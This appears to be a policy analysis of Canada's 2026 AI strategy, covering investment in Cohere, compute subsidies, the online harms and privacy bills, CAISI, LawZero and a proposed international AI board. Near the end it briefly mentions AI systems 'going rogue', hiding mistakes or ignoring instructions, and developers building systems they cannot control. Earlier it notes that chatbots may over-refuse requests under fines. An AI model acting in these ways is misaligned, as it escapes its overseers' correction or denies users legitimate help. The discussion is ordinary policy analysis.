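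Cohere is also central to the partnership with Germany. The two governments founded the Sovereign Technology Alliance in February 2026 to share AI models and digital infrastructure, fund joint research, and agree on how to test AI systems. ISED wants other democracies to join so that members can pool their purchasing power and open public contracts to each other's companies. *Ottawa investing up to $1.6B in Canadian AI company Cohere* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Cohere announced a merger with Aleph Alpha, a German AI developer, in April. Cohere was still completing the deal in late October, according to *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (Rieger, 2026). Solomon had announced further cooperation with Germany's digital minister at the ALL IN conference in September.

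He then went to Berlin for Germany's Digital Summit, where he spoke about the alliance and met ministers from Germany, France and the Netherlands, as well as companies including SAP. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada's international AI partnerships* (2026) mostly describes discussions. The firmest results it mentions, support for Cohere and an investment in LawZero, had been announced earlier. Karsten Wildberger, the German minister, described the approach as "sovereignty through partnership". That is more accurate than "sovereignty" alone, because sharing a model with Germany makes Canada less dependent on American companies but doesn't give either country sole control of it.

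### How much control would Canada gain?

The strategy calls for Canadians to control the country's AI infrastructure under Canadian law, with no foreign government able to cut it off. Today's AI industry can't meet that standard. ISED acknowledges that factories abroad make almost all the graphics processors that AI runs on, and that foreign companies own and control most of Canada's AI data centres and cloud services.

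The planned construction would only partly reduce the second of these dependencies. ISED estimates that Canada's commercial users will need 5.5 gigawatts of AI compute by 2030. The 850 megawatts under negotiation would cover about 15% of that, and the full 2.3 gigawatts about 42%. ISED expects much of the rest to come from hyperscalers, the large, mostly American cloud companies, and says Canada will keep welcoming them where they bring clear benefits.

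Canadian ownership would still have some value. A hospital that keeps its records with a Canadian company in a Canadian data centre is less exposed to foreign courts and to a foreign supplier's decision to end the service. A chip shortage or a foreign ban on chip exports could still affect it, though installed machines would keep running for a while. The government can therefore reasonably claim that its plan gives some users a choice of supplier and better legal protection. But the strategy's promise to move "from reliance to resilience" comes close to claiming that the plan makes Canada independent, which would be wrong.

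### Compute for smaller firms

Solomon made his main compute announcement of the autumn in Toronto on 26 November. The Compute Access Fund will now cover up to 80% of what a firm spends with a Canadian-owned provider, up from 67%, and up to 50% of what it spends with any other. *Canada adds C$700M to its AI compute fund, favouring home-grown clouds* (Stan, 2026) reported the fund's accompanying expansion to $1 billion, but the added money was the $700 million already promised in June.

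Under these rates, a firm pays 20 cents on the dollar to a Canadian provider and 50 cents to a foreign one, so the Canadian provider can charge up to two and a half times as much before it costs the firm more. This gives firms a strong incentive to buy Canadian, but it also lets Canadian providers raise their prices at public expense. Public money can still go to foreign clouds, but only at the lower rate.

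The AI Compute Access Fund has been slow to commit its money. Solomon named 45 more recipients of over $52 million in total, bringing commitments to about $118 million for 89 companies. That is less than 12% of the fund and less than half of its original $300 million, an amount that demand had far exceeded. Applicants need fewer than 500 employees, a product to sell, an agreement with a compute provider, and either revenue or a substantial first round of venture capital, which excludes the youngest start-ups. The latest call is open only to health and life science companies, until 4 January 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Canadian govt boosts investment in AI Compute Access Fund*.

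Small firms have trouble finding computing capacity to buy, which a discount cannot solve. "Almost nobody has capacity available at any price," Ali Asaria of the start-up Transformer Lab told BetaKit. Nichols (2026) explained in *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* that data centre builders need large commitments from customers before lenders will finance construction. Demand is so high that builders can choose customers with plenty of money and good credit, usually established foreign companies.

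In the federal budget of 5 November, the government addressed this by promising Canadian AI companies access to 500 megawatts of sovereign compute through backstops and offtake agreements. Under a backstop, the government covers losses if a customer fails to pay, and under an offtake agreement, a buyer commits in advance to purchase what a project will produce. The government appears to want to combine and guarantee the orders of many small firms, so that a builder can treat them as one reliable customer.

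Sean Mullin, a former economic adviser to the prime minister who helped design the earlier $2 billion compute strategy, thought 500 megawatts was a reasonable target. That is well above the 300 megawatts of AI data centre capacity that the Boston Consulting Group counted in Canada, but Mullin expected it might be only a small share of demand by 2028 or 2029. Bell alone is planning a 1.2-gigawatt centre in Saskatchewan. Jaxson Khan of Aperture AI thought Canada could gain a competitive advantage if the government gets the terms right. The terms, which were still under development in November, matter because taxpayers would bear the loss if the start-ups failed or the price of compute fell.

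Help for ordinary businesses that might use AI is harder to trace. The regional agencies are to spend the $500 million for adoption and commercialisation, and Digital Journal reported an expansion of federal AI support across the Prairies in the autumn. Without regional totals or a count of the firms that have started using AI as a result, there is no way to tell how much this support has increased adoption.

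### Investors, taxes and companies that leave

Investors wanted tax cuts more than programmes. Before the budget, the Council of Canadian Innovators and groups representing venture capital and angel investors campaigned for a Canadian version of an American rule that exempts from tax much of the gain on shares in qualifying small companies. They also wanted investors to be able to defer tax on a gain by reinvesting the money in another Canadian company. Build Canada, the advocacy group whose chair had urged Solomon to avoid new regulations, wanted the government to stop taxing profits that companies reinvest. The Canadian Federation of Independent Business asked for a cut in the small-business tax rate from 9% to 6%. *What's in Budget 2026 for Canadian tech?* (Nichols, 2026) collected these requests and quoted a policy insider who complained that the government had so many priorities that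 none stood out.

In the budget, the government responded to the first request with a Canada Growth Incentive, which McIntyre's *Tech CEOs and investors get big tax breaks in a Liberal budget* (2026) described as an attempt to match the American rule. In June, ISED had promised that the finance department would look for ways to encourage investors to put their gains into new Canadian AI companies. The budget also let businesses of all sizes deduct the full cost of most new investments. Xinhua's *Canada unveils Budget 2026 to kickstart "investment supercycle"* (2026) reported that this will cut the effective tax rate on new business investment from 13% to 6.4%, the lowest among major economies.

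Solomon cited that rate in responding to the American chipmaker AMD's acquisition of Taalas, a Toronto company that designs AI chips. The acquisition came in the same year that the strategy promised to strengthen chip design in Canada. Nichols quotes him lamenting that Canada plants the seed and grows the plant, but "someone else harvests it" and the country loses the headquarters and the intellectual property. He argued that the budget would help stop this by making Canada the best place to invest.

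Lower taxes on investment give a company a reason to expand in Canada, but they do much less to discourage its owners from accepting a foreign offer. A tax break on the sale of shares could even make selling more attractive, since a founder who sells to AMD can benefit as much as one who sells to a Canadian buyer. The deferral that investors requested was closer to Solomon's purpose, because they would have had to reinvest in Canada to benefit from it.

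## Safety laws, frontier AI and the response of safety advocates

The government announced its $1.6 billion stake in Cohere less than five months after publishing its strategy. Safety laws take longer because Parliament has to pass them. By early December 2026, it had passed neither of the two main bills, one on online harms and one on privacy. Of the measures below, only the first is law.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on AI developers |
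|---|---|---|
| Existing laws on privacy, crime and products such as medical devices | In force | Cover some uses of AI |
| Bill C-34, on online harms | In committee in the House of Commons | Would give major chatbots a duty of care |
| Bill C-36, on privacy | Introduced in June 2026 | Would govern personal data and automated decisions |
| $50 million for CAISI | Funding announced | No new legal duties |
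| $150 million for LawZero | Funding announced | No new legal duties |
| Trusted AI certification and watermarking | Promised in the strategy | No legal duties so far |
| Technology Stability Board | Proposed to other governments | None |

### The online harms bill and its chatbot rules

Culture Minister Marc Miller introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. It was the government's third attempt at such a law, after a failed consultation in 2021 and a bill that died in January 2025 along with AIDA (Geist, 2026, *Everything All At Once*). C-34 would create a Digital Safety Commission and place a duty of care on large social media platforms and major AI chatbots. Each company would have to write a child safety plan and get the commission to approve it. Taylor Owen had proposed much the same regulator when he advised Solomon's task force.

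The law firm Blakes notes that the bill covers the same seven categories of harmful content as its predecessor, including the sexual exploitation of children, incitement to violence, and intimate images shared without consent. The earlier bill expressly counted deepfakes among such images.

The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* says the law covers chatbots because they talk to users directly and persistently, and sometimes reinforce harmful behaviour or respond unsafely in sensitive situations. It adds that voluntary action by companies has not kept up. According to AI Governance Tracker's *Bill C-34*, the rules would apply to publicly accessible systems that hold human-like conversations over the internet. They would therefore not cover a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

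The Tumbler Ridge shooting of February 2026 has been part of the argument for the bill. *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026) reported that Miller cited it to the House heritage committee as an example of what online hate can lead to. For chatbots, however, the problem was reporting, because OpenAI had closed the attacker's account without telling the police. A safety plan would address this only if it stated when a company must report a threat. The drawback of such a rule is that companies would sometimes report people who were venting or writing fiction.

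Most of the debate has been about social media, especially the bill's ban on accounts for children under 16. A platform could get an exemption once the commission approved its safety plan, but the ban could start before the commission is ready. Conservative MP Jacob Mantle told the House that, by the government's estimates, the commission would need 12 to 18 months or more to start operating. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, concluded that millions of Canadians would have to prove their age to services that might later be exempt. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, advised the committee to delay the ban until the commission can judge the plans. The wait for the commission also affects chatbots, since nobody can approve their plans until it exists.

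Laidlaw also wanted the bill to require safety plans to cover addictive design, recommendation systems and content moderation. As drafted, the bill leaves dozens of such questions to later regulations. One government MP defended this by saying that a bill settling them all would run to 1,500 pages, which Geist found implausible. There is a reasonable case for leaving technical detail to a regulator when chatbots change every few months, but nobody, including the companies affected, yet knows how strict the chatbot rules will be.

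In *‘Waiting too long’* (Griffin, 2026), young campaigners said they wanted a stronger bill. According to Schuler's *OpenMedia to CHPC*, the digital rights group OpenMedia asked for a more independent commission, protection for users' rights in the safety plans, and a different approach to age checks. Free expression advocates fear that fines in the millions will push platforms to delete lawful speech. Chatbot companies would have a similar incentive to make their chatbots refuse too many requests.

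As of 5 December, the committee had one day of testimony left and will consider amendments in the new year. Miller said he was open to them. The Liberals have a majority, so he can largely decide which ones pass.

### The privacy bill

Solomon introduced his own bill, C-36, on 15 June 2026. It would replace the 25-year-old privacy law for private companies and recognise privacy as a fundamental right. The Canadian Press' *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children’s data, right to request deletion* (2026) described two of its main changes: higher standards for handling children's data, and a right to ask a company to delete personal information. In November Solomon presented the bill as a way to take down AI deepfakes. The right to deletion would give a victim a claim against the company holding the image, but punishing the person who made it falls under criminal law, which is Justice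 Minister Sean Fraser's responsibility.

Deletion is also harder to apply to AI than to an ordinary database, because a company that erases a customer's record cannot easily remove what a model learned from it in training.

C-36 would restrict surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses what it knows about a customer to decide how much to charge. Solomon said the government wanted to be "super careful" here, and the rules are unlikely to take effect before 2028, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada’s new surveillance pricing rules not likely to take effect before 2028* (2026). Some care is justified, because student fares and loyalty discounts also depend on personal information and few people want to ban them. The law as a whole may not be in force until about 2030, according to an estimate by Geist cited in Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties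 in Its History* (2026).

The law firm Gowling WLG puts the maximum penalty for certain offences at $25 million or 5% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The percentage applies once revenue passes $500 million, so the biggest AI companies could face fines far above $25 million. The firm advised companies to start assessing the effects on their compliance programmes and use of data immediately. Canadian companies would bear this cost as well as foreign ones, and Daniel Debow of Build Canada had warned Solomon during the consultation that new rules would discourage companies from using AI.

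Privacy advocates object mainly to who would enforce the law. C-36 would move privacy oversight of private companies from the Privacy Commissioner, who answers to Parliament, to a member of the new Digital Safety Commission. OpenMedia's *Fix Bill C-36* welcomed the rights to privacy and deletion but objected that the cabinet would appoint the commission and that it would report to Solomon, whose job includes attracting investment in AI.

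This arrangement would not by itself let Solomon direct an investigation, since many federal regulators report through a minister and still decide cases on their own. But there is a real conflict of interest, because the government is buying shares in Cohere, and a regulator linked to the minister who promotes Cohere would police how the company handles personal data. Leaving enforcement with the Privacy Commissioner would avoid this conflict, but the government would lose the convenience of a single regulator for platforms, chatbots and privacy.

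C-36 has moved more slowly than C-34. Parliament had recorded no second-reading debate on it by 25 August, and on 10 November Solomon still described it as legislation he had tabled.

### What would bind the developers of frontier AI

The two bills would apply to frontier developers mainly through their products. Under C-34, a company with a major public chatbot would have to protect its users, especially children, from harmful content. Under C-36, it would have to follow rules on personal data and on automated decisions about people. According to DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36*, AI for All had signalled that the government would address AI risks through such targeted laws rather than a general AI law.

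The two bills leave out much of AIDA, including the duty that the 2023 amendments would have placed on developers of general-purpose models to deal with risks before release. That duty would have applied whether or not the danger came from harmful content or misused data. For example, if a developer found that its new model could break into a power company's computers, the amended AIDA would have required it to deal with that risk before releasing the model. C-34's seven categories do not include hacking, and a privacy law would apply only if personal information was involved.

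Nothing replaces AIDA's offence of recklessly deploying a seriously harmful system or its specialised AI and Data Commissioner, either. C-36's provisions on automated decisions may restore part of AIDA's protection for people when AI systems are used to assess their applications for jobs or services. The new commission would have strong powers, but they would cover online services and privacy.

AIDA stalled in committee as part of the much larger Bill C-27, so there is a practical argument for the narrower bills. DLA Piper (2026) calls C-36 "a narrower and more focused instrument", and a focused bill has a better chance of passing. That is a good reason to separate privacy from AI, but it does not explain why the government, which has a majority, has no third bill for frontier models.

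### Testing, certification and LawZero

For frontier AI, the strategy relies on research and cooperation. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada promised the Canadian AI Safety Institute another $50 million to track new risks, do technical research and evaluate models openly. That is only about 2% of the new money in AI for All.

CAISI still cannot compel a company to hand over a model or stop a release, and the strategy's safety chapter offers it money but no legal powers. The strategy promises instead to "proactively work with frontier AI companies". Solomon said in November that the institute looks at model testing, evaluation, release and incident reporting.

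Voluntary access can still be useful. Companies may want a government's help in finding security flaws, and evaluators can learn a lot from models that are already public. But a company can refuse access, or grant it too late to affect a release, and it has most reason to do so when it expects bad results. Cohere is a partial exception, because continued work with CAISI is a condition of the government's investment. The government has no such contract with the larger American developers, whose models pose more of the frontier risk.

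The strategy also promised a Canada Trusted AI Certification to help people recognise trustworthy products. ISED did not say who would award it or what the criteria would be. A label could help a small firm choose between two accounting tools, and it might raise the trust that Solomon wants. It would do little about a dangerous product whose maker never applies. Certifying frontier models would be harder still, because developers replace them so often that a certificate could soon describe a model no longer in use.

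ISED plans to do more work on transparency, including watermarks that would identify AI-generated content, and to renew funding for the Standards Council of Canada's work on AI. Watermarks help when the developer cooperates, but people who want to deceive others can use a model that does not add them.

The government's largest investment in safety research is LawZero, where Bengio wants to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system with no goals of its own that estimates how likely statements are to be true. It could estimate how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm, and block the action if the risk was too high. Bengio believes he can design an AI that is incapable of going rogue. Even if he is right, the system could only block other developers' AIs if those developers installed it, and neither Canadian bill would require them to.

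Reports differ on who is paying the $150 million. Solomon described it in September as a Canadian investment that gave the country a "very leading" role (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety*, 2026). Seven weeks later, Jäger (2026) wrote in *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’* that Canada and Germany had invested the sum together. The first account is closer to the source because it reports what Solomon said, but he could have been claiming credit for a joint investment. Neither report gives a breakdown, so the safest reading is that Canada's share is at most $150 million. Even half that amount would exceed the new money for CAISI.

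### The Technology Stability Board

Canada can require a company to change a chatbot that Canadians use, but most frontier models come from laboratories abroad. If Ottawa alone blocked a model, its developer could release it everywhere else, and a cyberattack made with it could still reach Canada. This is the best argument for the international body that Carney and Solomon have proposed.

The idea followed a closed-door lunch at the G7 summit in Évian, France, in June 2026, where Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules. OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested an international forum for testing. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, reported that Canada supported the coalition but that the lunch produced no binding commitments.

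In mid-September, as warnings about AI were causing alarm in many countries, Carney said that a "technology stability" body like the Financial Stability Board would make sense. Solomon discussed AI safety with other G20 countries on 18 September and raised the proposed body with his G7 counterparts on 22 September. He said then that it would evaluate models before release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). By November he was describing a "cooperative mechanism" through which countries would "get together" on testing, evaluation, incident reporting and release, which could mean a series of meetings rather than a body that inspects models. Solomon has not said whether developers would have to submit their models, or what would happen if a model failed.

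Carney knows the model well, having chaired the Financial Stability Board from 2011 to 2018, while governor of the Bank of Canada and then of the Bank of England. The G20 created the board in 2009, after the financial crisis, to bring together finance ministries, central banks and regulators. It monitors risks to the financial system, coordinates standards and reviews whether its members have implemented them. It cannot fine a bank or overrule a government, and its decisions are not legally binding. For example, it publishes an annual list of the banks whose failure would endanger the world economy, and national regulators then make those banks hold more capital.

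A similar board for AI could agree on common tests without legal powers of its own, so that developers did not face a different set in every country. It could also share news of an incident before the same failure happened elsewhere. Its members would still need national regulators to enforce what they agreed. Canada has such a regulator for banks, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, but none for frontier AI. If the board agreed that a model was unsafe, CAISI could only repeat the warning.

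The board would also need the participation of the countries where the leading developers are based. In June 2025, Solomon had cited American and Chinese reluctance as a reason for Canada to hold back. That reluctance could now stop his board or reduce it to exchanging information. Canada could start with willing allies, and common tests would still be useful, but the allies could not control the release of American or Chinese models.

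When reporters asked Solomon on 23 September whether Canada was leading the effort, he said it was "advocating alongside our partners" and pointed to the chatbot rules and the investment in Bengio's work. He spoke more urgently on 3 December, telling reporters at a cybersecurity conference in Ottawa that something had to be set up "very quickly" because AI safety and cybersecurity could not wait, Karadeglija reported. After more than two months of diplomacy, he and Carney were still promoting the idea, and no government had announced the board's creation.

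### Solomon's answer on the alignment problem

Solomon gave his fullest public answer on frontier risk in Vancouver on 10 November, when Jäger asked him whether Canada should slow its adoption of AI and whether it had enough safeguards. He first disputed the claim that AI is unregulated, saying that a company still needs approval before it can release a medical device that uses AI.

He is right about that. Sector-specific rules work when a product has a specific purpose. A regulator can test whether software detects heart murmurs, because everyone agrees what it is supposed to do. But a general-purpose model can write code, give medical advice and operate other software, and no existing regulator is responsible for judging it as a whole before release.

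Solomon, who had begun his term by complaining of too many warnings, accepted that this was different. He called the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system reliably do what its makers intend, "a real concern". He described it as a case where people expect a system to do one thing and "it goes rogue and does something else".

Solomon's list of domestic responses fitted the problem poorly. It began with deletion, deepfakes, surveillance pricing and a digital regulator that would "have teeth". These measures deal with what companies and users do with AI, and would not help anyone find out whether a model was hiding its mistakes or ignoring instructions. The more relevant items came later: CAISI's testing, a partnership with the United Kingdom to track alignment problems, the proposed board, and Bengio's research. Solomon said that to solve the alignment problem, "you've got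 to build better AI".

Many safety researchers would agree with that sentence as far as it goes. Bengio founded LawZero to act on it, but he also wants limits on what others build in the meantime. In October 2025, during Solomon's public consultation, he signed an open statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that such a system can be made safe and controllable and the public strongly supports building it.

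Solomon is funding Bengio's research without adopting that position. This approach could make sense if safe designs arrived before dangerous systems, because a ban would then sacrifice a great deal for little benefit. The campaigners' case rests on companies building systems they cannot control before the research is finished. Solomon did not tell Jäger what Canada would do in that case, and none of the measures he listed yet gives the government the power to delay a model that fails a safety test.
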